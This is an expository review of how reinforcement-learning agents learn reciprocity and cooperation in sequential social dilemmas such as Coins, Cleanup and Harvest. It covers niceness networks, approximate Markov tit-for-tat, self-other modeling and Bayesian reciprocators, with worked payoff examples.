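Researchers study this problem in *sequential social dilemmas*, where players move around a small grid for hundreds of steps. As *Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out, these games have no fixed actions called "cooperate" and "defect", so someone has to assign those labels to patterns of behaviour.

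### The Coins game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced Coins, the simplest of these games, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. A red player and a blue player move one square at a time on a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player who steps onto a coin of either colour collects it and earns 1 point. If the coin was the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

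Taking any coin benefits the player who takes it, but taking the other player's coin costs the pair a point overall. Suppose that both colours appear equally often, that every coin finds a taker, and that two players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first. For every four coins, the average scores are then as follows (Red's score comes first):

| | Blue takes only blue coins | Blue takes any coin |
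|---|---|---|
| **Red takes only red coins** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Red takes any coin** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, so choosing how to behave in Coins is a prisoner's dilemma. But individual moves are not labelled as cooperation or defection. A step to the left may bring Red closer to a red coin, a blue coin or no coin.

### Measuring niceness

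A programmer could label each collected coin by hand, but would need new labels for the next game. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built an agent that learns a measure of helpfulness and applies it to both players. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which means they try out actions and shift towards those that bring more reward. One agent, the *innovator*, learns only to increase its own reward. The other, the *imitator*, is also penalised whenever it has been more or less helpful than the innovator.

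The imitator learns to predict its own future reward in two ways, counting later rewards for less. V(s) is its prediction given the innovator's situation s, and Q(s, a) is its prediction given that situation and the innovator's action a. The *niceness* of the action is the difference:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the imitator expects 4 points and the innovator's next step lowers that to 3.5, the step has a niceness of −0.5. In Coins, the trained network gave negative scores even to steps that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coins without reaching one.

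To judge a course of conduct, the imitator adds up the niceness of all the steps so far, giving older ones less weight:

N = n(latest step) + γ n(step before) + γ² n(step before that) + …

The researchers set γ to 0.95, so an action loses half its weight in about 14 steps. The imitator calculates N for the innovator and for itself, and its penalty is the square of the difference between the two values.

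The network has learned only how the innovator's actions affect the imitator. To calculate N for itself, the imitator swaps the roles and uses the same network to estimate how its own actions affect the innovator. This works only if the two players have the same actions, see the game in the same way and have matching payoffs. Coins does not quite meet these conditions, because taking a red coin is harmless when Red does it but harms Red when Blue does. Eccles and colleagues therefore swapped the coin colours in what the innovator sees, without changing the rules of the game. Both players then see their own coins in the same colour, so taking the other's coin looks the same whoever does it.

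The network also has little data on actions that the innovator rarely takes, so its estimates for them are unreliable. If the imitator took such actions, it could badly misjudge its own niceness. The researchers therefore added a second penalty that discourages the imitator from taking actions the innovator would be very unlikely to choose.

### A worked example

After training in Coins, the network assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin, and close to zero to everything else. Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins and then behaves well. Some steps later, the imitator gets a chance to take one of the innovator's coins. The table shows the penalty for each choice, before the researchers scale it to balance it against ordinary rewards.

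| Steps since the innovator took a coin | Innovator's N | Penalty if the imitator holds back | Penalty if the imitator takes a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.27 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 20 | −0.13 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| It never took one | 0 | 0 | 0.123 |

Retaliating reduces the penalty for the first 13 steps and increases it after that. The imitator therefore retaliates against recent harm but not older harm, and it has an incentive not to harm an innovator that has behaved well. The choice of γ determines how long after being harmed the imitator will still retaliate.

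Niceness compares an action with what the imitator already expected, so a harmful action scores close to zero if the imitator strongly expected it. Suppose the innovator is standing next to the imitator's coin, and only the possible loss of 2 points matters. If the innovator takes such coins 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.2, and taking the coin has a niceness of −1.8. If it takes them 90% of the time, the expected loss is 1.8, and taking the coin has a niceness of −0.2. A completely predictable defector would score zero, the same as a completely predictable cooperator.

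Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, had this problem with a related design. Their agents track the balance of how much each player has helped or harmed the other, relative to expectations, and earn extra reward for returning that help or harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a selfish learner, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The researchers' explanation is that once the learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as help, so their agent began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, which restarted the cycle.

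### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In Coins, an innovator paired with an imitator earned more in total than two selfish learners, and each player collected a larger share of its own coins. The pair fell short of the nearly perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich achieved with a different design.

Eccles and colleagues also used two games for five players, with one innovator and four imitators. In *Cleanup*, players earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste builds up in the river, and removing it earns nothing. Each player would prefer to stay with the apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow.

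In *Harvest*, eaten apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. In a two-player version in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), players who sometimes waited for regrowth and left each other alone earned about 0.3 points per step each, compared with about 0.06 for players who stripped the patches and stunned each other.

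In Cleanup, groups with imitators removed far more waste and ate far more apples than groups of selfish learners. The innovator went to clean the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it. The learned measure of niceness worked almost as well as a hand-written one that counted the waste each player removed.

In Harvest, groups with imitators at first did worse as they became faster at eating apples, but then recovered. The researchers measured restraint by how far into the game the average apple was eaten. Perfectly even eating would score 0.5. Selfish learners scored only 0.1 because they ate nearly everything early, while groups with imitators scored higher. The hand-written measure, which counted the apples left around each one eaten, gave better results than the network and needed less training.

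Two further experiments in Cleanup show what produced the cooperation. With only the pressure to choose the innovator's likely actions, and no niceness penalty, the group did no better than selfish learners. An imitator that gradually adopts the innovator's habits does not respond to what the innovator does within a game, so the innovator gains nothing by cleaning. With the niceness penalty alone, groups cooperated in some training runs but not in others.

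In the other experiment, the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators, put several copies of it together and let them keep learning. Cleaning and rewards soon fell. The innovator had cleaned because the imitators responded to it, and its copies did not respond to each other this way. This fits the threshold for reactive opponents, against whom cooperation benefits an agent only if their degree of reciprocity is high enough.

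### Switching between two trained policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich took a more direct approach, which they call *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*. Before meeting a partner, the agent learns two policies by playing many games against a copy of itself. Each copy is rewarded with the sum of both players' points when learning the cooperative policy, and with only its own points when learning the defecting policy.

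The agent starts with the cooperative policy. At each step, it compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If the two differ, the agent simulates the game many times from each action to estimate how many more points the partner can expect from the action it took. The agent adds this gain to a running total, the partner's "debit". Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to the cooperative policy.

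In a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a partner who defects alone gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3). If the punishment must be at least one and a half times the gain, the agent defects for two rounds, as Prudent Pavlov does. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, it then cooperates again whatever the partner did during those rounds.

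The table shows the average scores in Coins. Each row gives the score of the player named on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner uses approximate Markov tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Always defect** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Defecting against an unconditional cooperator raises a player's score from 68 to 109, but defecting against the reciprocating agent lowers it from 65 to 32. The agent still loses something to a defector because it keeps returning to cooperation.

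Another agent compared actions without estimating their value. It defected permanently once its partner did anything the cooperative policy would not have done. Two such agents scored 2 points each, no better than two defectors, because there are often several equally harmless ways to walk to a coin, and the agents could mistake a harmless route for defection. Bill and Rose had the same trouble with their levers, where matching actions by their effects worked but matching them by movement did not.

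The debit measures what the partner gains, whereas niceness measures what the agent loses. A theft in Coins involves both. But a partner who blocked the agent's path out of spite, without gaining anything, would add nothing to its debit and would go unpunished. An imitator with a niceness network would count the blocking as harmful.

Eccles and colleagues think that approximate Markov tit-for-tat did better in Coins because switching between two very different policies gives the partner a clearer signal. They also explain that it is hard to use in Cleanup because the agent needs an accurate simulation of the game and one cooperative policy to compare its partners with. In Cleanup, the group does best when some players clean while others eat, so a player who is eating may or may not be doing its part.

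### Responding to one's own rewards

Both designs require observing what the other player does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a game called Fishery, in which two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across. Young fish are worth 1 point. A player cooperates by letting them go, so that they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3 points to the other player.

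The researchers' solution, *consequentialist conditional cooperation*, does not classify the partner's actions at all. The agent has a cooperative and a defecting policy, which it learns in the same way as before. It cooperates as long as its own average reward is above a threshold,

T = (1 − α)ρ<sub>CC</sub> + αρ<sub>CD</sub>,

and defects otherwise. Here ρ<sub>CC</sub> is what it would average if both players cooperated, ρ<sub>CD</sub> is what it would average by cooperating with a defector, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

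With the standard payoffs and α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 points per round. Suppose the partner cooperates for nine rounds and then starts to defect. The agent's average falls to 2.7 after one defection, 2.45 after two and 2.25 after three, so the agent tolerates two defections and defects after the third. If the partner then cooperates while the agent defects, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize", the agent earns 5, its average rises to 2.46, and it cooperates again.

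They prove that in a long enough game, a partner who always cooperates receives the full benefit of mutual cooperation, and one who keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards do not depend on how the game began. A partner can still gain by defecting occasionally. In the example, a partner who defected in just under a fifth of rounds would keep the agent's average above 2.4 and earn almost 3.4 per round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Lowering α reduces this gain but makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for defection by its partner.

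In Fishery, these agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and limited their losses to defectors. They also did about as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earned 1 point and took 2 from the other player. In a second version, the other player lost 20 points with 10% probability and otherwise nothing. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps an agent that watched only its own rewards often noticed a defector too late, so its partners now did 5.7 points better by defecting than by cooperating. Partners of approximate Markov tit-for-tat still did 2.5 points better by cooperating, because that agent judged each action by its expected result.

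What an agent can observe largely settles which design it can use:

| Design | What it must see of the other player | Whose rewards it must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niceness network | Situation and actions | Its own | Needs players in matching positions and gives a less clear response |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Situation and actions | Both players' | Needs an accurate simulation of the game |
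| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | Nothing | Both players' in training, its own during play | Slow to notice defection when rewards depend on luck |

If the agent can simulate the game and knows the other player's rewards, approximate Markov tit-for-tat gives the best results. If it can watch the other player but does not know those rewards, it can learn a niceness network. If it cannot see the other player at all, it can use only its own rewards, and the game must be long enough for good and bad luck to even out.

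### Hidden rewards, unequal players and larger groups

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the clear response of two separate policies with the niceness network's ability to work without the other player's rewards. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an agent estimates how good each pair of actions is for itself, then swaps the two actions to estimate how good the pair is for its opponent.

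In a single round with the standard payoffs, if the agent expects its opponent to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and, after the swap, 3 to the opponent. Defecting is worth 5 to the agent and 0 to the opponent. If the agent adds the two values, cooperating scores higher, with 6 against 5. If it subtracts the opponent's value from its own, defecting scores higher, with 5 against 0. The agent simultaneously learns a cooperative policy from the sums and a hostile one from the differences, and switches between them according to a running tally of how cooperative the opponent has been. The researchers tested the method on several repeated games and a small version of Cleanup, and found that one such agent could bring ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. The method requires both players to have the same actions and face the same kind of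 dilemma, but their payoffs may differ in size.

An agent can also avoid the role swap by classifying only what others do. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify which of the other players' actions would most reduce the agent's own reward, and treated those as defections. In Coins, agents earned a combined 24.6 points with this detector and 0.01 without it. However, they retaliated using a separate power to deduct up to 1.1 points from each other, losing the same number themselves, rather than by taking coins. Adding this power makes the game easier to solve.

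A measure that an agent learns from one player and applies to the other is less reliable when the players are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* includes a version of Coins in which one player has an extra power. When that player takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for the next 25 steps. Its thefts therefore do more harm than the other player's, and a niceness network that had learned from one player's thefts would misestimate the harm done by the other's.

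Errors of this kind do not always destroy cooperation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents to judge how well others were doing by estimating what they themselves would have earned in the same position. These agents gave weight to others' outcomes but did not reciprocate. In one Cleanup test, two of the five players valued each apple at 2 points instead of 1, so the agents' judgements of each other were wrong. They still collected about as much in total as agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and the worst-off player did better. Limiting the agents' view did more damage. When each agent saw only a small window around itself, those that tried to reduce inequality often reacted to gaps that did not exist, and their cooperation collapsed.

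In larger groups, an agent may know who is defecting and still have no way to respond to that player alone. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put five different language models together in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. The group still had apples, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. If Claude had stopped cleaning in return, every player would have lost apples, including any that were still helping. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it found that the others ate them, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for teams of the weaker models. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason, since an agent with only one opponent knows whom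 to blame and can target its punishment.

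## Predicting an opponent from one's own decision process

A tit-for-tat player only has to classify what its opponent has already done. An agent that can also forecast the opponent's next action can plan around it. One way to forecast that action is for the agent to work out what it would do in the opponent's place.

Suppose that in the lever game Rose cooperates with probability p after her opponent cooperates and q after her opponent defects. If she has just sent water to Bill, he has seen his opponent cooperate, so she can forecast that he will send water with probability p. If she had held back, her forecast would be q. She needs no data about Bill, but the forecast is only as good as the match between their rules. If Rose plays tit-for-tat, she is always right when Bill does too, but if he always defects, she is wrong every time she has just cooperated.

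Two players who follow the same rule may still have different goals. Rose can work out Bill's situation by swapping their roles, and she can use her own rule as a model of his, but she has to infer his goal from his actions.

### Working out another player's goal

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent uses a single neural network both to choose its own actions and to predict the other player's. The network takes in the acting player's view of the situation, that player's goal and the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each possible action. To choose its own action, the agent enters its own view, its own goal and its best guess at the other's goal. To model the other player, it runs the same network with the same weights, but enters the other player's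 view and swaps the two goals.

The agent starts by treating all possible goals as equally likely. Each time the other player acts, the agent adjusts this guess, without changing the network, so that the network gives the observed action a higher probability. Suppose the other player steps left. In its place, the agent would have stepped left with probability 0.7 if it wanted red coins, 0.2 if it wanted blue and 0.1 if it wanted green. Because the agent would be most likely to step left if it wanted red coins, it shifts its guess towards red.

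The researchers compared these agents with three others. One had no model of the other player, and two learned to predict the other player's next action, one with an extra output on the main network and the other with a separate network. A fourth agent received the other player's true goal, to show how well an agent would do if it always guessed the goal correctly.

In the first task, two partners collected coins of three colours. Each had a secret colour, and coins of the third colour were useless. Their shared reward was the sum of the squares of the numbers of coins collected in each partner's colour, minus the square of the number of useless coins. Four coins of each partner's colour earned 16 + 16 = 32, while four of one, two of the other and two useless ones earned 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. Self Other-Modeling beat all three rivals, which picked up as many useless coins as coins of their partner's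 colour. Two of the rivals predicted the partner's actions correctly about half the time, but did not learn from this which coins were worth collecting.

In the second task, two players competed for scarce ingredients, and only one could complete its recipe. Self Other-Modeling agents won 75–80% of their games against each rival, but lost heavily to the agent that knew their goal. In the third task, one player had to stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. Self Other-Modeling did best again, but by a smaller margin. An agent could use its own policy to understand a partner at the switch only after learning to work the switch itself.

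Across the three tasks, the agents settled on the other player's correct goal in roughly 60–80% of games. In the first two tasks, they made most of their correct guesses within five steps. However, the players always had the same available actions, and the agents knew the short list of possible goals in advance. Raileanu and colleagues left the study of opponents who differ more from the agent to future work. None of the tasks called for reciprocity, since the players either shared a reward or competed for a single prize.

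### Predicting a policy instead of an action

In *Self-observation Principle*, Makino and Aihara (2008) tested a related idea in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Their agent kept a table of how its opponent responded to each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and changed an entry whenever the opponent responded differently. The sixteen possible tables, combined with the four possible outcomes of the last round, give 64 situations, and the agent learned by trial and error which action gave the best payoff in each.

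Other agents built the same table but used it only to predict the opponent's next action. A third group remembered only the last one, three or five rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 games between agents of each kind. Once learning had settled, agents that used the whole table averaged almost 3 points per round. The others averaged less because some pairs got stuck in patterns that included defection.

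While both players cooperate, the agent most needs to know whether its opponent would punish a defection. It can learn this only from the table, not from a predicted action.

The agents assumed that the opponent had a policy of the same form as a simple learner's, and they filled in the table's entries from the opponent's behaviour rather than from their own policy. This method relies less on similarity between agent and opponent than Self Other-Modeling does, and it allows for opponents who behave quite differently from the agent.

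### Judging another's outcome from one's own experience

An agent can also estimate how well another player is doing by using a model of its own reward. Mohamed and colleagues fitted such a model for each agent and applied it to the other players, whose rewards the agent could not see.

The simplest test was a game called Escape Room. With five players, at least three must pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever, because pulling it only helps someone else. Agents that valued the others' average outcome reached 17 without seeing anyone else's reward. They had learned from their own exits that the door was worth 10 points, so they recognised the benefit when another player stood there. However, the same players pulled the lever and lost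 points in every game.

In Cleanup, agents that disliked inequality did better with these estimates than with the true rewards. They produced more, and the poorest player earned more than twice as much. An agent that looks only at past rewards judges a player who has just eaten an apple to be far ahead of one who is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. The agents that used estimates also predicted what they themselves would later earn in the cleaner's position. The agents with true rewards did not in this comparison, so the improvement may come more from looking ahead than from judging by one's own experience.

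This kind of model also depends on the agent's own experience. An agent that only cleans stops eating apples and may forget their value. The researchers therefore kept retraining each agent on its own past rewards.

### Likeness as a reason to cooperate

So far, likeness has only helped agents to understand each other. Two theories make it a reason to cooperate, even in a single round.

In the usual analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, a player holds the opponent's action fixed and finds that defecting pays more. Sasidevan and Sinha (2018), in *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies*, object that this is inconsistent if the players are in the same position and each knows that the other reasons equally well. Whatever strategy one of them arrives at, the other must arrive at too. Under this assumption, which they call *co-action*, a player should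 choose the probability p of cooperating that would be best if both players used it. With S = 0, the expected payoff is

W = p²R + p(1 − p)T + (1 − p)²P.

With the standard payoffs this becomes 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 when both always defect to 3 when both always cooperate, so both players should cooperate. The same holds whenever T is no more than 2R. If T were 7, the best choice would be to cooperate with probability 5/6, for an average payoff of about 3.08. Even though both players would use this strategy, one would sometimes defect while the other cooperated.

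In a repeated game, players who use the last round to judge whether they are alike play win-stay-lose-shift. If they took the same action, they assume they are in the same position and both cooperate. If they took different actions, they go back to the usual analysis and both defect.

One matching action is weak evidence that two players reason alike, since after mutual defection a co-action player assumes that even an unconditional defector reasons as it does. The derivation also does not show that players would follow the rule if they could deviate unilaterally, and with the standard payoffs they would not. Sasidevan and Sinha exclude such deviations by assuming that after mutual cooperation neither player can change strategy without the other.

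Their extension to larger groups has a similar weakness. Each player takes one action against everyone else, and those who acted alike in the last round move together in the next. Sasidevan and Sinha set both P and S to 0 for simplicity. With three players, T = 5 and R = 3, a group with one defector never changes. The two cooperators earn 3 each per round and the defector earns 10, although each player would earn 6 if everyone cooperated. The cooperators don't switch because they would earn nothing if both defected. Sasidevan and Sinha emphasise that cooperators end up in the majority, but here the defector exploits that majority. With four players and the same payoffs, an even split can persist, so cooperators may not even be a majority.

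### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) model agents that have beliefs about how alike the players are and revise those beliefs, rather than assuming that the players are alike.

An ordinary learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats those actions as coming from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues describe an *embedded* agent, which also predicts its own actions. It assigns probabilities to many possible "universes", each a complete description of how the agent and everything around it behave. For each available action, the agent works out what to expect if it turned out to take that action. It takes the action with the best prospects, then updates its beliefs using both the action and what follows, whereas an ordinary agent would learn only from what follows.

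An embedded agent's own choice can therefore tell it something about its opponent. Suppose it believes that with probability s the opponent will act as it does, and that otherwise the opponent will cooperate with probability k regardless. With the standard payoffs, the agent expects

- 3s + 3k(1 − s) from cooperating
- s + (1 + 4k)(1 − s) from defecting.

Cooperating is better when 2s > (1 + k)(1 − s). If opponents unlike the agent always defect, s only has to exceed 1/3. If s is above 1/2, the agent should cooperate whatever the value of k. In the extreme case, the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays an exact copy of itself, so s = 1 and the agent compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

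Mutual cooperation in a single round cannot be a Nash equilibrium, so the researchers define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* uses the true similarities between the agents instead of their beliefs. The researchers prove that embedded agents eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium if each initially gave the true universe some probability.

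That condition is hard to meet because an agent's true universe contains other agents that are making predictions about that agent. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealised agents can meet it while considering every universe that a computer could simulate. These agents also consider universes with shorter descriptions more probable. Describing two similar agents takes less information than describing two different ones, so each agent expects others to be somewhat like itself before it has interacted with them.

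Many decision theorists would reject the last step. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action brings about. Since the players move at the same time, cooperating cannot cause the opponent to cooperate, so the agent should defect even against its copy. Meulemans and colleagues instead use evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges an action by what it should expect given that it has taken that action. They chose it partly because it makes more cooperation possible and partly because current AI models estimate probabilities of this kind. Those are reasons to study such agents, but a causal theorist could accept both and still defect. The researchers also point out that the likeness between two AI systems can be real, since both may come from the same base model.

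### When the opponent is not alike

Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it thinks the opponent will probably cooperate. If it relies on projection alone, it reasons that it would cooperate in the opponent's place, and so expects cooperation in every round. An unconditional defector then earns 5 points per round and the agent earns nothing.

Observed play should correct the mistake. Suppose the agent considers two kinds of opponent, one like itself, which cooperates in 95% of rounds, and a defector, which cooperates in 5%. By Bayes' rule, each defection divides the odds that the opponent is like the agent by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the agent starts 90% sure that the opponent is like itself, the odds are 9 to 1. After one defection they fall to about 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%, and the agent stops cooperating. The table shows six rounds against an opponent that always defects.

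| Initial belief that the opponent is like the agent | Rounds of cooperation | Agent's score | Defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | 30 |

At 90% the agent does as well as a tit-for-tat player, but at 100% no evidence can change its mind, because it has assigned zero probability to the truth.

An agent can also err by expecting too little cooperation. Suppose it starts 90% sure that the opponent is a defector, but the opponent plays tit-for-tat. The agent defects in the first round and sees the opponent cooperate. This lowers its probability that the opponent is a defector to 32%, so it cooperates in the second round, just as the opponent retaliates. The retaliation raises the probability to 90% again, and the agent defects in the third round. The two keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each.

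The agent goes wrong here because it sorts opponents into cooperators and defectors without considering what they were responding to. If it had estimated the opponent's p and q separately, it would have recognised the second-round defection as a response to its own. The Bayesian Reciprocator, a recent design, goes further and infers whether another player shares its motives.

An accurate forecast protects an agent only if the agent can act on it. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that model an opponent as having the same structure as themselves, then use the opponent's moves to estimate how inclined it is to cooperate, reciprocate and care about others. Each agent gives a fixed weight λ to the opponent's payoff and 1 − λ to its own.

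If such an agent looks one round ahead and expects the opponent to cooperate with probability x, then under the standard payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting lowers its own expected payoff by 1 + x and raises the opponent's by 4 − x. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when λ is greater than (1 + x)/5. This threshold is 0.4 when the agent is sure the opponent will cooperate and 0.2 when it is sure the opponent will defect. Predicting defection more confidently makes the agent more willing to cooperate, because cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff less and raises the opponent's more.

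In the simulations, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with one that had λ = 0 and always defected, and fell 5 points further behind every round. Learning to predict the opponent did not make selfish agents cooperate. Agents that looked several rounds ahead cooperated much more with a tit-for-tat player because they could foresee how it would respond.

### Learning the opponent's policy from scratch

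An agent can avoid projection errors by assuming nothing about its opponent. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, Taiji and Ikegami gave each player a neural network that began with random settings and learned to predict the opponent's moves from the player's own. Before every move, the player used the network to predict the score of each of the 1,024 possible sequences of its next ten actions, and chose the sequence with the highest score.

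This worked well against fixed strategies. After ten opening rounds with preset moves, the player had learned to predict tit-for-tat perfectly, and it cooperated for at least the next 100 rounds. Against tit-for-two-tats, it learned to defect in every other round.

Two such learners did much worse against each other. The researchers started both with the belief that the other played tit-for-tat, which should have kept them cooperating. The beliefs soon drifted, cooperation broke down, and in one example both players were defecting permanently after about 210 rounds. Each changed its behaviour whenever its model of the other changed, so neither had a fixed strategy for the other to learn. Players that modelled their opponent as a learner, and so tried to predict its model of them, also ended in mutual defection.

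Each of these players assumed that its opponent followed a simple rule, but the opponent was also learning, so none of the models the player considered was correct. Meulemans and colleagues' condition on initial beliefs is meant to rule this out. Taiji and Ikegami found a cruder remedy, in which players stopped refining their models once these were nearly perfect. Some pairs then settled into stable cooperation, occasionally because each had modelled the other incorrectly.

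Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control*, tested four learning agents against tit-for-tat and other opponents in five games, with 1,000 rounds per pairing. Three of the agents learned to predict the opponent's next action. They could predict opponents that always made the same move, but had more trouble with tit-for-tat. The agent that always chose the best reply to its prediction was wrong almost half the time in two of the games: the stag hunt, where cooperation is best for both players but risky, and a game in which the players had to choose different actions to earn anything.

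Freire and colleagues say the errors arose because tit-for-tat's next action depends on the agent's last action, which the predictor did not take into account. But by their description, the predictor received the outcome of the previous round, which reveals both players' actions, so it may also have failed to learn from information it had. The errors fell sharply in a version with simulated robots, which could watch each other move and change course before the round ended.

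A reciprocating agent that predicts others from itself would not have this difficulty. When Rose puts herself in Bill's position, her own last action becomes the other player's last action, which is what her rule responds to. So from the first round, without any training, her forecast of Bill depends on her own behaviour.

### Whether an agent needs to use itself as a model

Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019), in *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, argue that using oneself as a model of others greatly reduces the learning needed. They compared three kinds of animal in an evolutionary model. The first responds to another individual's behaviour by instinct, and the second responds using what it has learned from watching others. The third uses its own experience of acting to predict what the other individual will do.

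In a simple version of the model, an animal gains experience at rate r and its lessons go out of date at rate k, so on average it knows the right response r/(r + k) of the time. Suppose k is 10 and r would be 50 for an animal that spent all its time on one kind of experience. An animal that spends 5% of its time watching others and 95% acting for itself then has r = 2.5 for watching and 47.5 for acting. It knows the right response to another's behaviour only 20% of the time, but the right action of its own 83% of the time. If others are like it, it can use what it knows about its own actions to make up for what it hasn't seen of theirs. Instinct did best in stable worlds, watching did best when there was plenty to watch, and simulation did best when conditions changed often and social information was scarce.

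Simulation has two drawbacks. First, it goes wrong when individuals differ, although simulators still did best in some conditions even when individuals had a 50% chance of responding differently to a given situation. Differences also slow down animals that learn by watching, because they see each type of behaviour less often. Second, simulation can cause accidental copying. An animal that sees another attacked should perhaps keep away, but simulating the victim may trigger its own urge to fight. In the researchers' examples, accidental copying happened in 0.5–2% of interactions. Evolution did not remove it, because stronger inhibition would have made the simulations less accurate or suppressed actions that the animal needed for itself.

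In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts much of this as an account of people. He argues that brains are too complicated for a person to work out another's from scratch, so people have to use their own as a stand-in. But he thinks an AI would not need to do this. It could set aside computing power for a separate model of the other mind, built on different principles if that mind worked differently, and keep the model's states apart from its own. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could predict people's reactions, and even cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma, without putting itself in their place.

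The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mafessoni and Lachmann's case depends on the observer having seen little, while Yudkowsky's concerns what a sufficiently capable machine could work out. A separate model of the opponent avoids accidental copying, but in a game of six rounds even a powerful machine has only a few moves to learn from, so it needs some initial assumption about how the opponent will play. Assuming that the opponent shares its policy is reasonable only if the two were built alike. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from a model of itself and correct it by watching what others do. Albarracin and colleagues' agents similarly rely on a standard model of a payoff-seeking player until their estimates from observed play agree with one another.

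Raileanu and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct test, since they compared Self Other-Modeling with a method that used a separate network to predict the other player. That method did clearly worse in two tasks and slightly worse in the third. But Self Other-Modeling also had an advantage unrelated to modeling the other player on itself, because it searched a known list of goals while the separate network predicted only actions. A fairer test would give both methods the same list and vary how closely the opponent resembled the agent.

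## Cooperating with those who appear to share one's motives

Players who are alike may have a reason to cooperate, but a player rarely knows at the start whether its opponent is like itself. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós et al., 2025) presents an agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, that estimates during play how likely each other player is to have the same motives as itself, and weights that player's payoffs by that probability. This requires categories that fit both players' motives, rather than both players' actions as in tit-for-tat.

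### Caring in proportion to a belief

A Reciprocator chooses the action that maximises

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ BᵢⱼRⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is its estimate of the probability that player j has this same utility function. The sum runs over all the other players. The definition refers to itself, since a Reciprocator is an agent that cares about Reciprocators. If it is sure that another player is one, it values that player's payoff as much as its own. If it is sure of the opposite, it ignores that player's payoff.

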